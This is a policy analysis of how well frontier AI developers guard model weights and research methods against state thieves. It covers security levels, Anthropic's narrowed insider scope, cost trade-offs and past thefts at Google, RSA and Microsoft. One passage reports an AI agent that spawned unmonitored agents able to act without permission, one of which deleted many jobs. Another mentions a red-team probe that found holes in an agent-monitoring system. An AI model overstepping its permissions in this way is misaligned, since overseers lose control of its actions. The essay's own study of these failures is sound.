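In October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had broadly achieved both projects' aims. For one, it had studied which systems would take longest to adapt to a fully isolated network, and had run real tasks in prototype environments to test how much productivity would be lost. It had listed the controls it would need, had begun introducing them in its working systems, and planned to start running models in isolated environments soon, but it had paid less attention to physical security. The other project had produced a working check on which weights an answer came from.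 In the process, Anthropic had added digital signatures to all internal traffic to and from its models, which had already exposed one harmless fault.

The update doesn't say how much security slows work, so outsiders still can't tell whether the slowdown is closer to 2% or 20%. The plan to start by isolating running models fits Brundage's view, because a finished model only has to receive questions and return answers, while researchers constantly bring in code and data.

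The timing is still a problem because the broader programme's target date is July 2027, and Anthropic thinks its models might be able to automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It would then have a model at the capability level for which it recommends SL4 for everyone, possibly before it had finished ordinary hardening.

### Why methods cost more to protect than weights

Protecting algorithmic secrets slows a company even more, because researchers have to discuss them to do their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found 44 ways to steal these secrets. Six of them, including questioning former employees and reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder, don't appear in RAND's study of model weights.

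The main defence is to divide a company into compartments, so that each person knows only some of the secrets. This can hinder research even on a modest scale. Two hundred researchers who can all talk freely form 19,900 pairs. Dividing them into four closed groups of 50 leaves 4,900. A spy in one group now learns perhaps a quarter of the secrets, but about three-quarters of the pairs can no longer discuss their work, and some of those conversations would have produced new methods.

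Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels for protecting methods, which parallel the levels for weights. The first two are mostly good ordinary practice and impose little burden. The third requires formal compartments with code names, a ban on personal devices for research and monitoring of staff for unusual behaviour. The fourth affects employees' private lives by requiring reports on relationships, limiting foreign travel and allowing remote work only from approved places. At the fifth, staff work on the most sensitive methods only in isolated facilities, perhaps with living quarters on site, and nobody can belong to more than one of the top compartments. That last rule is especially hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different areas.

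The 20 experts behind the study mostly agreed that such measures would be very costly and were necessary to stop state attackers, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth that cost. The study mentions that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its methods at the second. Brundage similarly expects that protecting a large share of the methods would cost too much.

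The pressure to move fast weakens the commercial argument even for research methods, where it ought to be strongest. A rival can use stolen methods in every later model, so a company has an excellent business reason to guard them. But the strictest protection would slow the discovery of new methods, and some methods give an advantage for only weeks before somebody else finds them. A company may do better by staying fast and accepting some leaks.

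### What could make strict security pay

Better tools could reduce the slowdown. Brundage cites single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many services and is both safer and more convenient than a separate password for each. In the example with companies A and B, strict security would be profitable for either company acting alone if better tools cut the profit that company lost by being slower from $4 billion to less than $1 billion. Anthropic's experience with ASL-3 suggests that companies can sometimes improve security substantially without falling behind, but the ASL-3 safeguards aren't designed to stop the most capable states.

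Customers might also pay for security. Brundage suggests that governments awarding contracts could consider whether a supplier has chips that protect weights even during computation. Contracts open only to strict companies would change both companies' choices if they were worth more than $3 billion in profit to each. Private customers are less likely to provide that incentive. They want their own documents protected, but they can't easily check how well a company guards its weights, and they may lose nothing if a foreign state copies those weights.

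A more basic objection is that a theft could destroy the lead that the company sacrificed security to keep. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaked methods could wipe out advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. Suppose that a theft by a competitor would erase the whole lead of the company that is three months ahead, and that strict security would cut the chance of such a theft during the year from 50% to 10%. Security would then save an average of 1.2 months of lead, but a 10% slowdown would lose 1.3 months, so the two effects would roughly cancel out.

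This argument is good when the thief is a competitor or would pass the model to one. It is weaker when a state wants the model for its army or police, and it doesn't account for honest competitors, who gain when strict security slows a company down. The slowdown is also immediate and certain, while the theft may never happen.

### Whether money can solve the problem

A donor who paid A's $1 billion bill for staff and equipment would not change A's decision, because being slower would still cost A $4 billion in profit, while strict security would prevent only $2 billion in theft losses. Persuading both companies would take more than $3 billion each, or over $6 billion in total. That would be a bargain for a government, since it would cut outsiders' expected losses by $45 billion, but few charities could afford it.

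A law requiring both companies to adopt strict security, with a large enough penalty, would achieve the same result without a subsidy. Each company would earn $9 billion instead of $8 billion, so both should welcome it. Real companies are less alike, and one that relies on speed or whose security is further behind might expect to lose from the same law and oppose it.

Funders can do more by changing the conditions under which companies decide. They can pay for research into tools that reduce the slowdown from strict security, and for ways to check whether a company is as secure as it claims. A company that cares only about profit would still prefer ordinary security even if it knew its competitor's was strict, but checks could matter a great deal to a company that would be strict if it could trust its competitors to be strict too. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors depends on strong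 evidence about them, and the company admits that it often won't have enough information.

Anthropic thinks the best arrangement is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough. Until then, it suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this voluntarily. It also wants countries to harmonise their rules. A security law that slowed every American company by 10% would keep them level with each other but let foreign competitors gain on them, unless those competitors had been keeping up by stealing. Legislators are more likely to require measures that slow research by 2% than by 20%, so research into less disruptive protection would make such a law easier to pass.

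## How well the leading companies are protected against states

If AI companies protect their models only as far as is profitable, they should be fairly good at stopping thieves who would take their customers and much worse at stopping foreign governments. Evidence from 2026 allows a partial test of this prediction, mostly for Anthropic, which publishes regular reports on the risks from its models.

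### The December 2026 reviews

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were highly vulnerable to hackers working for China and other states. Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below SL3 (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). SL3 should stop criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. Neither company had reached SL4 or SL5, the levels designed to protect against states.

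Press accounts of the rating differ slightly. *חשש בארה"ב* ("Concern in the US", 2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, also places the companies at the third level (SL3) or slightly below it, while Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) places both below it. Reuters said it couldn't verify the report independently. RAND's levels are cumulative, so a company that misses even one SL3 requirement is below SL3, and a company rated "just below" might lack one measure or several.

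Anthropic disputed the reported findings, saying that RAND had no access to its internal systems when it made the assessments. This is a real weakness, because an outside reviewer can't see protections that a company keeps quiet about and may rate it too low. But an outside reviewer can't see internal vulnerabilities either, so a review with full access could just as easily have produced a lower rating. A METR staff member with inside access spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

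Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the *Financial Times* that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", and that SL3 was well below the level needed to keep out a state like China. She said she and others had been warning about this for years.

Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies' spending on cybersecurity doesn't match their warnings about risk. She thinks they could do much more and that the government should require it. Outsiders can't check her comparison because the companies don't publish their security budgets. There is an economic reason to expect such a mismatch, though, since companies warn about harm to everyone but mainly consider harm to themselves when they set budgets.

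### Whom Anthropic plans to stop

Anthropic protects its most capable models under its own standard, ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is not one of RAND's levels. According to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company aims to be highly protected against most attackers who try to steal the weights, including cybercriminals, hacktivists, corporate spies and staff without access to the systems that process the weights.

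Anthropic leaves three groups out:

- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example by inventing a new method of attack or compromising an employee
- about ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing, which can build new attacks from software flaws that nobody else knows about
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access

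The exclusion of insiders matters to the December rating because RAND's SL3 should stop an insider who already has access, and Anthropic doesn't promise to do that. Its stated goal therefore falls short of SL3 on this point, regardless of how much RAND could see of its systems. Anthropic may well do better than it promises, since it has hired investigators to watch for spies among its staff.

The February report describes ten of the company's main controls.

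| Control | How it helps |
| --- | --- |
| Limits on outgoing data | Copying terabytes of weights takes longer and is easier to notice |
| Approval by a second employee | One compromised person or account isn't enough to reach the weights |
| Approved software only | Malware can't run on an employee's device, however it got there |
| Hardware security keys | A fake login page can't collect everything a thief needs |
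| Approved devices only | Nobody can log in to systems with weights from a computer Anthropic doesn't manage |
| Storage restrictions | Nobody can save the weights outside the protected area |
| Hourly logins for powerful accounts | A stolen login soon stops working |
| Separated networks | A break-in to a less sensitive system doesn't lead straight to the weights |
| Central monitoring | Software looks for suspicious patterns across the whole company |
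| Approved network locations | Stolen credentials don't work from the thief's own computers |

About half of these controls deal with stolen logins and malicious software, a criminal's usual tools. Those controls do less against an engineer who has a valid login and an approved laptop, or against a state that has found a previously unknown flaw in the approved software. The data limits and the second approval help more in those cases, but Anthropic claims only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

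Anthropic published its next risk report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, lists the same ten controls and says that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without revealing which six. Hiding a weakness from attackers is reasonable, but because of the redactions, readers can't tell how complete the protection is.

Anthropic made a big security effort in spring 2026, between the two reports, but the August report still treats sophisticated insiders and states that use new chains of unknown flaws as out of scope. The effort probably improved Anthropic's defenses against the attackers it already planned to stop, without extending them to states.

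Anthropic also says that neither it nor any other frontier developer meets the higher bar, though it is investing heavily to get there. It can't know its competitors' defences in detail, and a company with a weakness has a reason to say that everyone shares it. But the December ratings support the claim in OpenAI's case.

### Controls that failed without anyone noticing

A list of controls doesn't show whether they are all switched on. The August report covers two failures that did not involve stolen weights but are relevant to how well the company would detect a theft.

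From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology requests were off for all the contractors who rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so nothing alerted the company. When Anthropic later reviewed the messages it still had, it found no evidence of worrying misuse.

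In the other case, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that could act without asking permission, and the company's monitoring didn't cover them. Staff found out only because one of these agents deleted a large number of jobs, apparently by mistake. Anthropic has since added controls that would very probably have prevented this, but its monitoring still doesn't cover every employee or all use of such clusters.

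A thief who copied a file from the same place would have deleted nothing, but Anthropic might still have noticed the theft, since it monitors its networks separately from its agents. However, state attackers have time to look for forgotten settings and old instructions, and a company growing this fast will keep producing them.

Anthropic can react quickly to problems it knows about. When contractors gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in April, the company took about two weeks to find out, then cut them off within 90 minutes.

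### How Anthropic narrowed its promise in 2025

Anthropic used to promise protection against more insiders. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose changes it logs publicly, at first excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the ASL-3 security standard. On 14 May 2025 the company amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, and described the change as a minor revision. Later that month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under the standard (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025).

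The company narrowed the standard shortly before first having to meet it. The people it excluded from the standard are the ones a foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit, because they already have access to the systems that process the weights. That makes it hard to see the change as minor, even if it made the promise more realistic.

Six months later, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that Anthropic was probably breaking even the policy's narrower promise of strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Anthropic sells access to Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights sit in many of those companies' data centres. If a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, its espionage team would have almost unlimited physical access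 to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty, so Anthropic couldn't be highly protected against such a team.

He didn't consider this reckless and wasn't sure whether good security at Anthropic would be good for the world. He thought there was about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth attempting within a year.

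Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every environment, including cloud platforms, and had made no exceptions. Holden Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, said that the May 2025 change put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve such theft unless AI became far more capable.

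Habryka and Karnofsky then argued about who counts as an insider. Habryka and the people he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, perhaps 50 to 100 of whom would have the relevant access. He estimated that it would include 2,000 to 3,000 people if it covered everyone at the cloud companies who could reach the machines. Karnofsky pointed to a US government definition of insider threats that he thought supported a broader reading. He later explained that he had meant only people with authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against cloud staff who could touch the machines but lacked that access, though he said he didn't know all the details.

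Another participant defended the cloud providers, noting that Amazon has designed its servers so that none of its own staff can read a customer's data. The security firm NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps in it. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of getting in. He added that Anthropic itself had published a paper on the measures data centres would need to withstand such attacks, and that most of those measures weren't standard practice.

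Habryka seems right that the policy was unclear, and Karnofsky seems right that Amazon is unlikely to steal from a business partner. The companies have not published enough for outsiders to settle the technical question. For protection against states, however, whether an executive would order a theft matters less than how many engineers have access. A state can recruit a cloud company's engineers without the company's permission, and each additional data centre gives it more engineers to approach.

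Karnofsky, who works at a leading AI company, also argued that insiders are less of a worry because the company "has self-interested reasons" to keep the group small and vetted, so a formal promise would add relatively little. This is a small version of the objection that commercial incentives already take care of security. His reasoning works well for an employee who might take the weights to a competitor, but less well for one who might give them to a foreign army, because the company would lose less from that theft and have less reason to pay for the extra vetting that would prevent it.

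In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It dropped the detailed lists of required controls, which it had found too rigid, but kept the ASL-3 label. The February risk report repeats the old definition of a sophisticated insider almost word for word, so the status of cloud staff is about as unclear as before. Without the lists, outsiders also have less to check the company against. The new risk reports partly make up for this, but Williams and Freund note that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

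### What other companies promise

Other companies' promises are broadly similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares published policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In every policy, the developer commits to protecting the weights of more dangerous models against increasingly sophisticated thieves. The policies also set conditions for halting development or release if the company's precautions aren't good enough.

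Taken literally, these promises require a company either to become able to stop states or to stop building more dangerous models. But the company usually judges for itself whether a model is dangerous enough to trigger the promise and whether its protection is sufficient. It can also change the policy, as Anthropic did. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to admit a constraint than to leave a promise in its policy that it won't honour, but they worry that other developers will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

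The companies' common promise to improve security doesn't show that commercial incentives are enough to make them do so. They tend to promise protection against stronger attackers later, as models become more dangerous, which suggests that they don't expect to need it for their own sake now.

### Why the gap may grow

The August risk report gives three reasons why protecting weights will become harder. Anthropic keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with less mature security than others, so there are more places to attack. AI models are improving faster than defences, which makes determined attackers more sophisticated. And as the company blocks other ways to get at its models' abilities, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

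The growing number of data centres shows that commercial incentives can work against security as well as for it. Serving customers through several clouds brings in revenue, but it also means more copies of the weights, on machines that other companies run. A company that wants to sell access to hundreds of thousands of businesses can't keep its weights in one well-guarded place, as it would if security were its only aim.

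Anthropic has strong commercial reasons to prevent distillation, since the copies compete with its own products. It now shortens and paraphrases some of what its models write while they work, to make the text less useful for training a rival. It also wants to check customers more strictly and keep more of their data. These steps make it harder to get a model's abilities by buying access, so they too give states that want those abilities more reason to steal the model's weights. Part of the risk therefore shifts from distillation, which costs Anthropic sales, to weight theft, which mostly harms other people.

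Theft of the weights is also becoming more dangerous. The August report revealed a model called "Model 2", which appears to be more powerful than Mythos and which Anthropic doesn't plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the company still protects its models only to ASL-3. He thinks it would be extremely bad if somebody stole Model 2.

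Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are much stricter than its own practice. It recommends that companies ensure the theft of weights wouldn't significantly raise the risk of a catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have high levels of access, but its security for its own models doesn't cover such insiders.

The secrets at stake include undisclosed discoveries as well as model weights. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that such discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects much of the world's data. Eight companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged organisations to move to newer encryption methods as soon as possible. As ynet notes, US authorities said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread, but states can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have the means.

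A way of breaking encryption may be the clearest case of a secret worth far more to a thief than to the AI company that discovered it. The company can't easily sell it, and would lose hardly any customers if a foreign intelligence service stole it. The people whose messages the service then read would bear almost all the harm. They have no say in how the company stores the discovery, and most will never find out that it exists.

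### Whether a state has already stolen a model

No leading AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of one of its closed models. The two leaks RAND described, from Meta and Mistral, are different because the weights became public, which made the leaks obvious. The accounts of the December reviews describe how exposed the companies are and what could happen after a theft, but no actual theft.

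The absence of a publicly confirmed theft is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model. If someone put the chance of such a theft at 50%, and expected one in four to become public, hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 43%. If they expected one in ten to become public, it should fall to about 47%. The absence of a confirmed theft is stronger evidence that criminals haven't stolen a model, because they would probably reveal the theft by trying to sell the weights or demanding a ransom.

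It does have one practical effect: a government that wants to require better protection has no victim to point to.

### Two explanations for the gap

The leading companies are about as well protected as we would expect if they bought only the security worth buying for themselves. Anthropic, for example, plans to defend against hackers who would demand a ransom and rivals who would sell a cheaper copy of its models, but not against governments, which would take few of its customers.

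But states are also the hardest attackers to stop. If no company could keep them out at any price, even one that cared about the harm to others would have to leave them out of its security goals. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible, and Anthropic has doubts about isolating its networks within one or two years. The thieves who cost a company least are also the ones it has most trouble stopping, so a lack of protection against states could reflect either weak incentives or the difficulty of the task.

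Anthropic also leaves sophisticated insiders out of scope, and this exclusion is more informative because such people can do a lot of commercial damage. An engineer who took Anthropic's weights and methods to a rival would cost the company dearly, so a small private loss can't explain the exclusion. More likely, stopping such people is very difficult, or it would slow research more than the company can bear. The second reason would still be commercial, but it would depend on the burden of protection instead of the size of the loss.

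The December rating also doesn't quite fit the commercial explanation. If the companies haven't fully reached SL3, they are still exposed to some of the criminals and industrial spies they have most reason to fear. They may be behind, as Anthropic admits it was before its spring effort, or the last few SL3 measures may cost more than they would save.

Some evidence suggests that better protection is available to customers who pay for it. The February report describes a version of Claude for national security work, which runs on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret material. Every user must have a security clearance and work within an approved network. So Anthropic and Amazon could provide much stricter conditions when a customer insisted on them.

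This doesn't prove that Anthropic could protect all its weights in the same way. The strict conditions are mainly meant to protect the government's information, and nobody has shown publicly that they would stop a state from stealing a model. Securing a cloud for a limited number of cleared officials is also easier than securing one for the general public. And the model was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which a thief could try to steal from the ordinary clouds where Anthropic also runs it.

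Both explanations may be partly true, because earlier spending might have solved a problem that no budget can solve this year. Designing new hardware and learning to work on isolated networks take years. Rosen says that people have been warning for years, and RAND set out the requirements for SL5 in 2024. A company that weighed only its own losses would have had little reason to start this work then, and by the time its models were dangerous enough to justify the effort, no amount of money would have secured them quickly.

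Several kinds of evidence could separate the explanations.

| What outsiders would need to see | If companies are stopping where it pays | If the problem is still unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security measures that staff proposed and managers refused | A long list, refused because of cost or lost speed | A short list, because the company funded everything that looked workable |
| A test attack by a state's own specialists on a small system with every known protection | The system holds, but the company doesn't extend it to its main models | The specialists get in anyway |
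| Ratings of companies with very different security budgets | The bigger spenders do clearly better against states | All of them get about the same rating |
| What happens when a law or a large contract demands SL4 | Companies reach it within a year or two | Companies miss the deadline, or give up the contract |

The first of these would be the easiest to obtain, since the companies presumably already have the records. A reviewer could read them in confidence and publish only the number of refusals and the reasons for them. Comparing budgets would need more care, because a company that faces more attacks may spend more and still be no safer.

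The test attack would be the most direct evidence. Anthropic has already run some of its work in prototype isolated environments, mainly to find out how much productivity it would lose. Having a government team attack such a prototype would show whether the protection is worth that loss. If the team failed, Anthropic could no longer say that it was unable to meet the higher standard, and it would have to explain which of its models didn't need the same protection. If the team succeeded, the companies would have good grounds for saying that money alone won't keep states out, and engineers would know which part of the design to work on next.

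## How other holders of valuable secrets fared

Companies and governments were guarding secrets from foreign states long before AI models became valuable. Some lost their secrets despite having strong reasons to protect them. The details of these cases help show whether they could have done better or whether nobody could have stopped the attackers.

Three thefts from technology companies are especially useful cases because the companies or investigators later described them publicly. According to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, the industry links all three to one Chinese hacking group that researchers have tracked for more than 20 years.

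### Google in 2009

In late 2009 hackers broke into Google and stole intellectual property, in a campaign known as Operation Aurora. It hit more than two dozen other companies, but only Google confirmed being a victim and publicly blamed China. Google's president of global affairs, Walker (2022), recalled in a speech that the other companies either hadn't discovered the attacks or hadn't wanted to disclose them.

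The group wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it, and how they managed their cryptographic keys. This information is mainly useful for getting into other people's accounts. Spies won't use it to launch a competing product, so the owner may lose few sales.

Walker did not estimate what the theft cost, but he was frank about the flaw in Google's security, which he called "crunchy on the outside, chewy in the middle". Anyone who got past the outer defences had wide access inside. Google responded with BeyondCorp, a redesign in which each service checks who is asking for access instead of trusting anyone on the company's network. It also founded Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in its own and other companies' software. By 2022 it had committed $10 billion over five years to cybersecurity, some of it for open-source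 software that anyone can use.

This is good evidence that a company will spend heavily after a theft and sometimes pay for security that also benefits others. But the change was slow. In the Berkman Klein Center's *9 Years After* (2019), the security executive Andy Ellis, whose company was working towards the same kind of design, said it had taken nine years to work out what they wanted and achieve it. AI companies can copy much of the finished design, so they shouldn't need nine years for this part of their security.

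### RSA in 2011

RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a changing code that users type in when logging on. In March 2011 it announced that attackers had taken information about the product. The Cyber Safety Review Board says that they stole secret keys used to generate the codes, at a time when tens of millions of people used the tokens. Because RSA sold security, it's hard to think of a company with a better commercial reason to prevent such a theft.

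The thieves were probably more interested in RSA's customers than in RSA. In *Written Testimony* to Congress, the company's chairman, Coviello (2011), described a growing pattern of attacking one organisation to attack another. He knew of one later attack that partly relied on the stolen information, and its target had reported that the attack failed. Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID* identifies the target as the defence contractor Lockheed Martin.

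RSA noticed the theft while it was happening, which was unusual. Coviello cited a Verizon study in which victims had learned of the breach from outsiders in 86% of cases. RSA contacted thousands of customers with advice and offered to exchange their tokens. Coviello concluded that organisations should assume a break-in is probable, if not inevitable, and concentrate on detecting and disrupting attackers once they are inside.

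RSA's parent company, EMC, recorded a $66.3 million charge in the second quarter of 2011 to cover investigating the attack, strengthening its own systems and helping customers (EMC (2011)). The charge was about 9% of RSA's revenue for the previous year, but only 1.4% of EMC's revenue for the quarter. EMC still reported record second-quarter sales, and RSA's revenue was 13% higher than a year earlier. A year later, EMC expected to release an unused part of the reserve equal to about 0.1% of its annual revenue (StorageNewsletter's *EMC* (2012)), or roughly $20 million.

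If EMC had expected such a theft once every ten years and had counted only this charge, preventing it completely would have been worth about $6.6 million a year. That is 0.03% of the revenue EMC expected in 2011, far too little to pay for security that stops a determined state.

The charge leaves out some losses, though. Customers can't replace a login system in a few weeks, so some may have left later, which one quarter of strong sales wouldn't show. The charge also excludes the time and money that thousands of customers spent checking their systems and replacing tokens, except where RSA helped to pay. On the other hand, it includes improvements to EMC's own systems, which may have been worth buying anyway.

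One company's accounts can't establish what thefts usually cost. An AI developer could lose far more than EMC did if a stolen copy of its model competed with the original. EMC's experience is closer to what an AI company might face if a state stole its weights for spying.

### Microsoft in 2023

When somebody logs in to a Microsoft service, Microsoft gives their computer a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail server lets in anyone whose pass has a valid signature, so a thief with the key can make a pass for any account the key covers.

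In 2023 the same Chinese group had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key should have worked only for personal accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software meant it also opened the mailboxes of businesses and governments. The spies got into the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

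Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped replacing them altogether after a major cloud outage linked to that process in 2021. It also had no automatic warning when a key became too old. An outage angers paying customers immediately, while an old key does no harm until somebody steals it, and even then the harm may fall on other people.

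The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its own staff had written. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive licence. By March 2024, after working through 46 theories, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the thieves had obtained the key.

The Board called the intrusion preventable and blamed a corporate culture at Microsoft that gave security too little priority. The Board's strongest evidence is that other large cloud companies had controls that could have blocked or detected this kind of attack, and that all of them had worked to redesign their systems after the earlier thefts from Google and RSA.

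The same comparison gives the objection some support. Microsoft's competitors had similar commercial reasons to protect their keys, and they did so without a law requiring it. The profit motive seems to have been enough for several companies, but not for Microsoft, which held the State Department's email. Someone trying to steal an AI model may likewise need only one company with weak security.

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says the company then put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to work on security for 11 months. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, that is about $6 billion of labour. Microsoft moved its signing keys into hardware modules, which can sign a pass without releasing the key, and automated the replacement of those keys. It also made security part of every employee's performance review and linked senior leaders' pay to security.

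The programme covered far more than signing keys, and the theft wasn't the only reason for it. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that another state's hackers had reached its corporate email. Two months later the Board recommended that Microsoft consider delaying new features until its security had improved substantially, much as Anthropic later chose to do. Microsoft's figures measure effort and progress against its own goals. By April 2025 it had nearly completed five of its 28 objectives and made significant progress on 11 more. Even so, a company that could assign 34,000 engineers after an attack could have afforded automatic key replacement before it.

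### Why keys are easier to protect than weights

The competitors' controls are the closest thing to a success in the Board's report, although the Board doesn't describe a state trying and failing to get past them. Lockheed Martin is a more direct case, because someone attacked it with stolen information and, according to the company, didn't get in. RSA's quick warning may have helped.

Signing keys have several advantages over an AI company's secrets.

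| | Signing key | Model weights | Training methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Short enough to fit in an email | Terabytes | Sometimes a sentence or two |
| Where the owner uses it | On a few machines that sign passes | On thousands of chips, often in several companies' data centres | In researchers' daily conversations and code |
| What the owner can do after a theft | Replace the key, which makes the copy useless | Train a better model, while the copy keeps working | Find better methods, while the thief keeps the old ones |

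When Microsoft cancelled the stolen key in June 2023, it saw the spies go back to sending fake emails almost at once. An AI company can't cancel stolen weights, and it can't rely on routine replacement, which protects a key's owner even from thefts nobody has noticed.

Size is the one point in favour of weights, since a thief can carry off a key in an instant.

### Owners with even more at stake

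Owners have also lost secrets that were central to their work. These cases are relevant because an AI company might care more about its weights than Microsoft did about one old key. Jeffrey Ladish, who used to work on security at Anthropic, gives several examples in the 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

Chinese hackers stole many of the designs for the F-35 fighter. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone. Many companies were building the F-35 together, and the hackers broke into the less secure ones first, then used them to reach others. Chinese hackers also took 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including the forms on which applicants for security clearances list their debts, relationships and foreign contacts.

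Commercial incentives can't explain the second theft, because the owner was a government. It bore much of the harm itself and had to withdraw CIA officers whom China could now identify. So making an owner bear the full social loss from a theft isn't enough to protect a secret. The owner also has to notice the danger, find skilled people and fix old systems before somebody attacks.

The 2022 theft from the chipmaker Nvidia poses a different problem for the objection. A group called Lapsus$, which Ladish describes as not much more than some teenagers, took source code, information about graphics cards, and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. They got in by tricking people, without using any unknown software flaws. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest in stopping this sort of attacker but failed to do so.

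These cases are public because somebody discovered the theft, so they can't show how often owners protect their secrets. Successful defences rarely make the news, and many thefts don't either. Ladish says that most of the targets in leaked NSA records never appeared in public reports of attacks.

Ladish accepts that AI companies have real incentives to protect their weights. He thinks these might take most companies to SL3 and some to SL4, but not to SL5. By what he admits is a rough guess, SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that didn't, so he concludes that governments will have to be heavily involved.

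### What happened when somebody wrote rules

In several dangerous or sensitive industries, governments or trade bodies set security rules instead of leaving security to each company. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study paid for partly with gifts from Open Philanthropy, compares how such rules began in the United States, what they required and how compliance was checked. It covers industries including nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and card payments. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI companies at the time.

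The study found that the bodies behind these rules believed market forces alone were insufficient. Their belief doesn't show how much companies would have spent without rules. The founders' reasons varied. About 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site, and most of them have no say in how its owner guards it. In electricity, one careless company could bring down a grid it shared with others. Rules for government contractors were mostly a condition of handling the government's own secrets, and Mitch and colleagues don't count these rules as a response to market failure.

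The card industry's security rules are the best example for supporters of the objection. After widespread fraud, the industry wrote its own standard for every shop, bank and payment company that handles card data, without a government requiring it. These businesses depended on one another and could agree on common requirements. AI companies could in principle do the same, but the victims of a stolen model, such as a foreign surveillance target or a hospital under attack, aren't part of the industry and have no say in its rules.

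Rules work by making poor security more expensive for a company. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would save the company only $4 million in expected losses. Without a rule, the company won't buy it. A $20 million fine with a 50% chance of being caught raises the expected cost of going without the safeguard to $14 million, so the company buys it. If the chance of being caught is only 10%, the expected cost is $6 million, and the company still won't buy it.

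The record bears out how much checking matters. American health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, and at one point the responsible office had 60 investigators, or one for every 17,000 or so. The study describes similar trouble elsewhere:

| Industry | What pushes companies to comply | What reviewers found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Health care | Fines, a public list of large breaches, and prison in the worst cases | Many organisations lacked basic safeguards when officials began auditing them |
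| Defence contracting | Eligibility for contracts | Contractors who had vouched for their own security lacked measures such as a second proof of identity at login |
| Electricity | Voluntary standards at first, then legal penalties after a 2005 law | The standards left out some recommended cybersecurity practices |
| Card payments | Certification under the industry's own standard | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so insecure businesses received certificates |
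| Chemicals | Official review of each site's security plan | The government hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than ten years |

Nuclear regulators have the strongest sanction, because they can suspend the licence a power company needs to run a reactor. Regulators in most of these industries use punishment sparingly, and usually give a company time to correct its faults first.

It is much less clear whether the rules prevented thefts or attacks. Mitch and colleagues say that too little data is public to draw firm conclusions about which approach produces the best security. Their evidence shows that companies often fall short when nobody independent checks, even if they have a legal duty and the law provides for penalties. This counts against relying on AI companies' promises, and against assuming that a law alone would fix the problem, particularly one enforced by a small office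 with old guidance.

### How far AI companies differ

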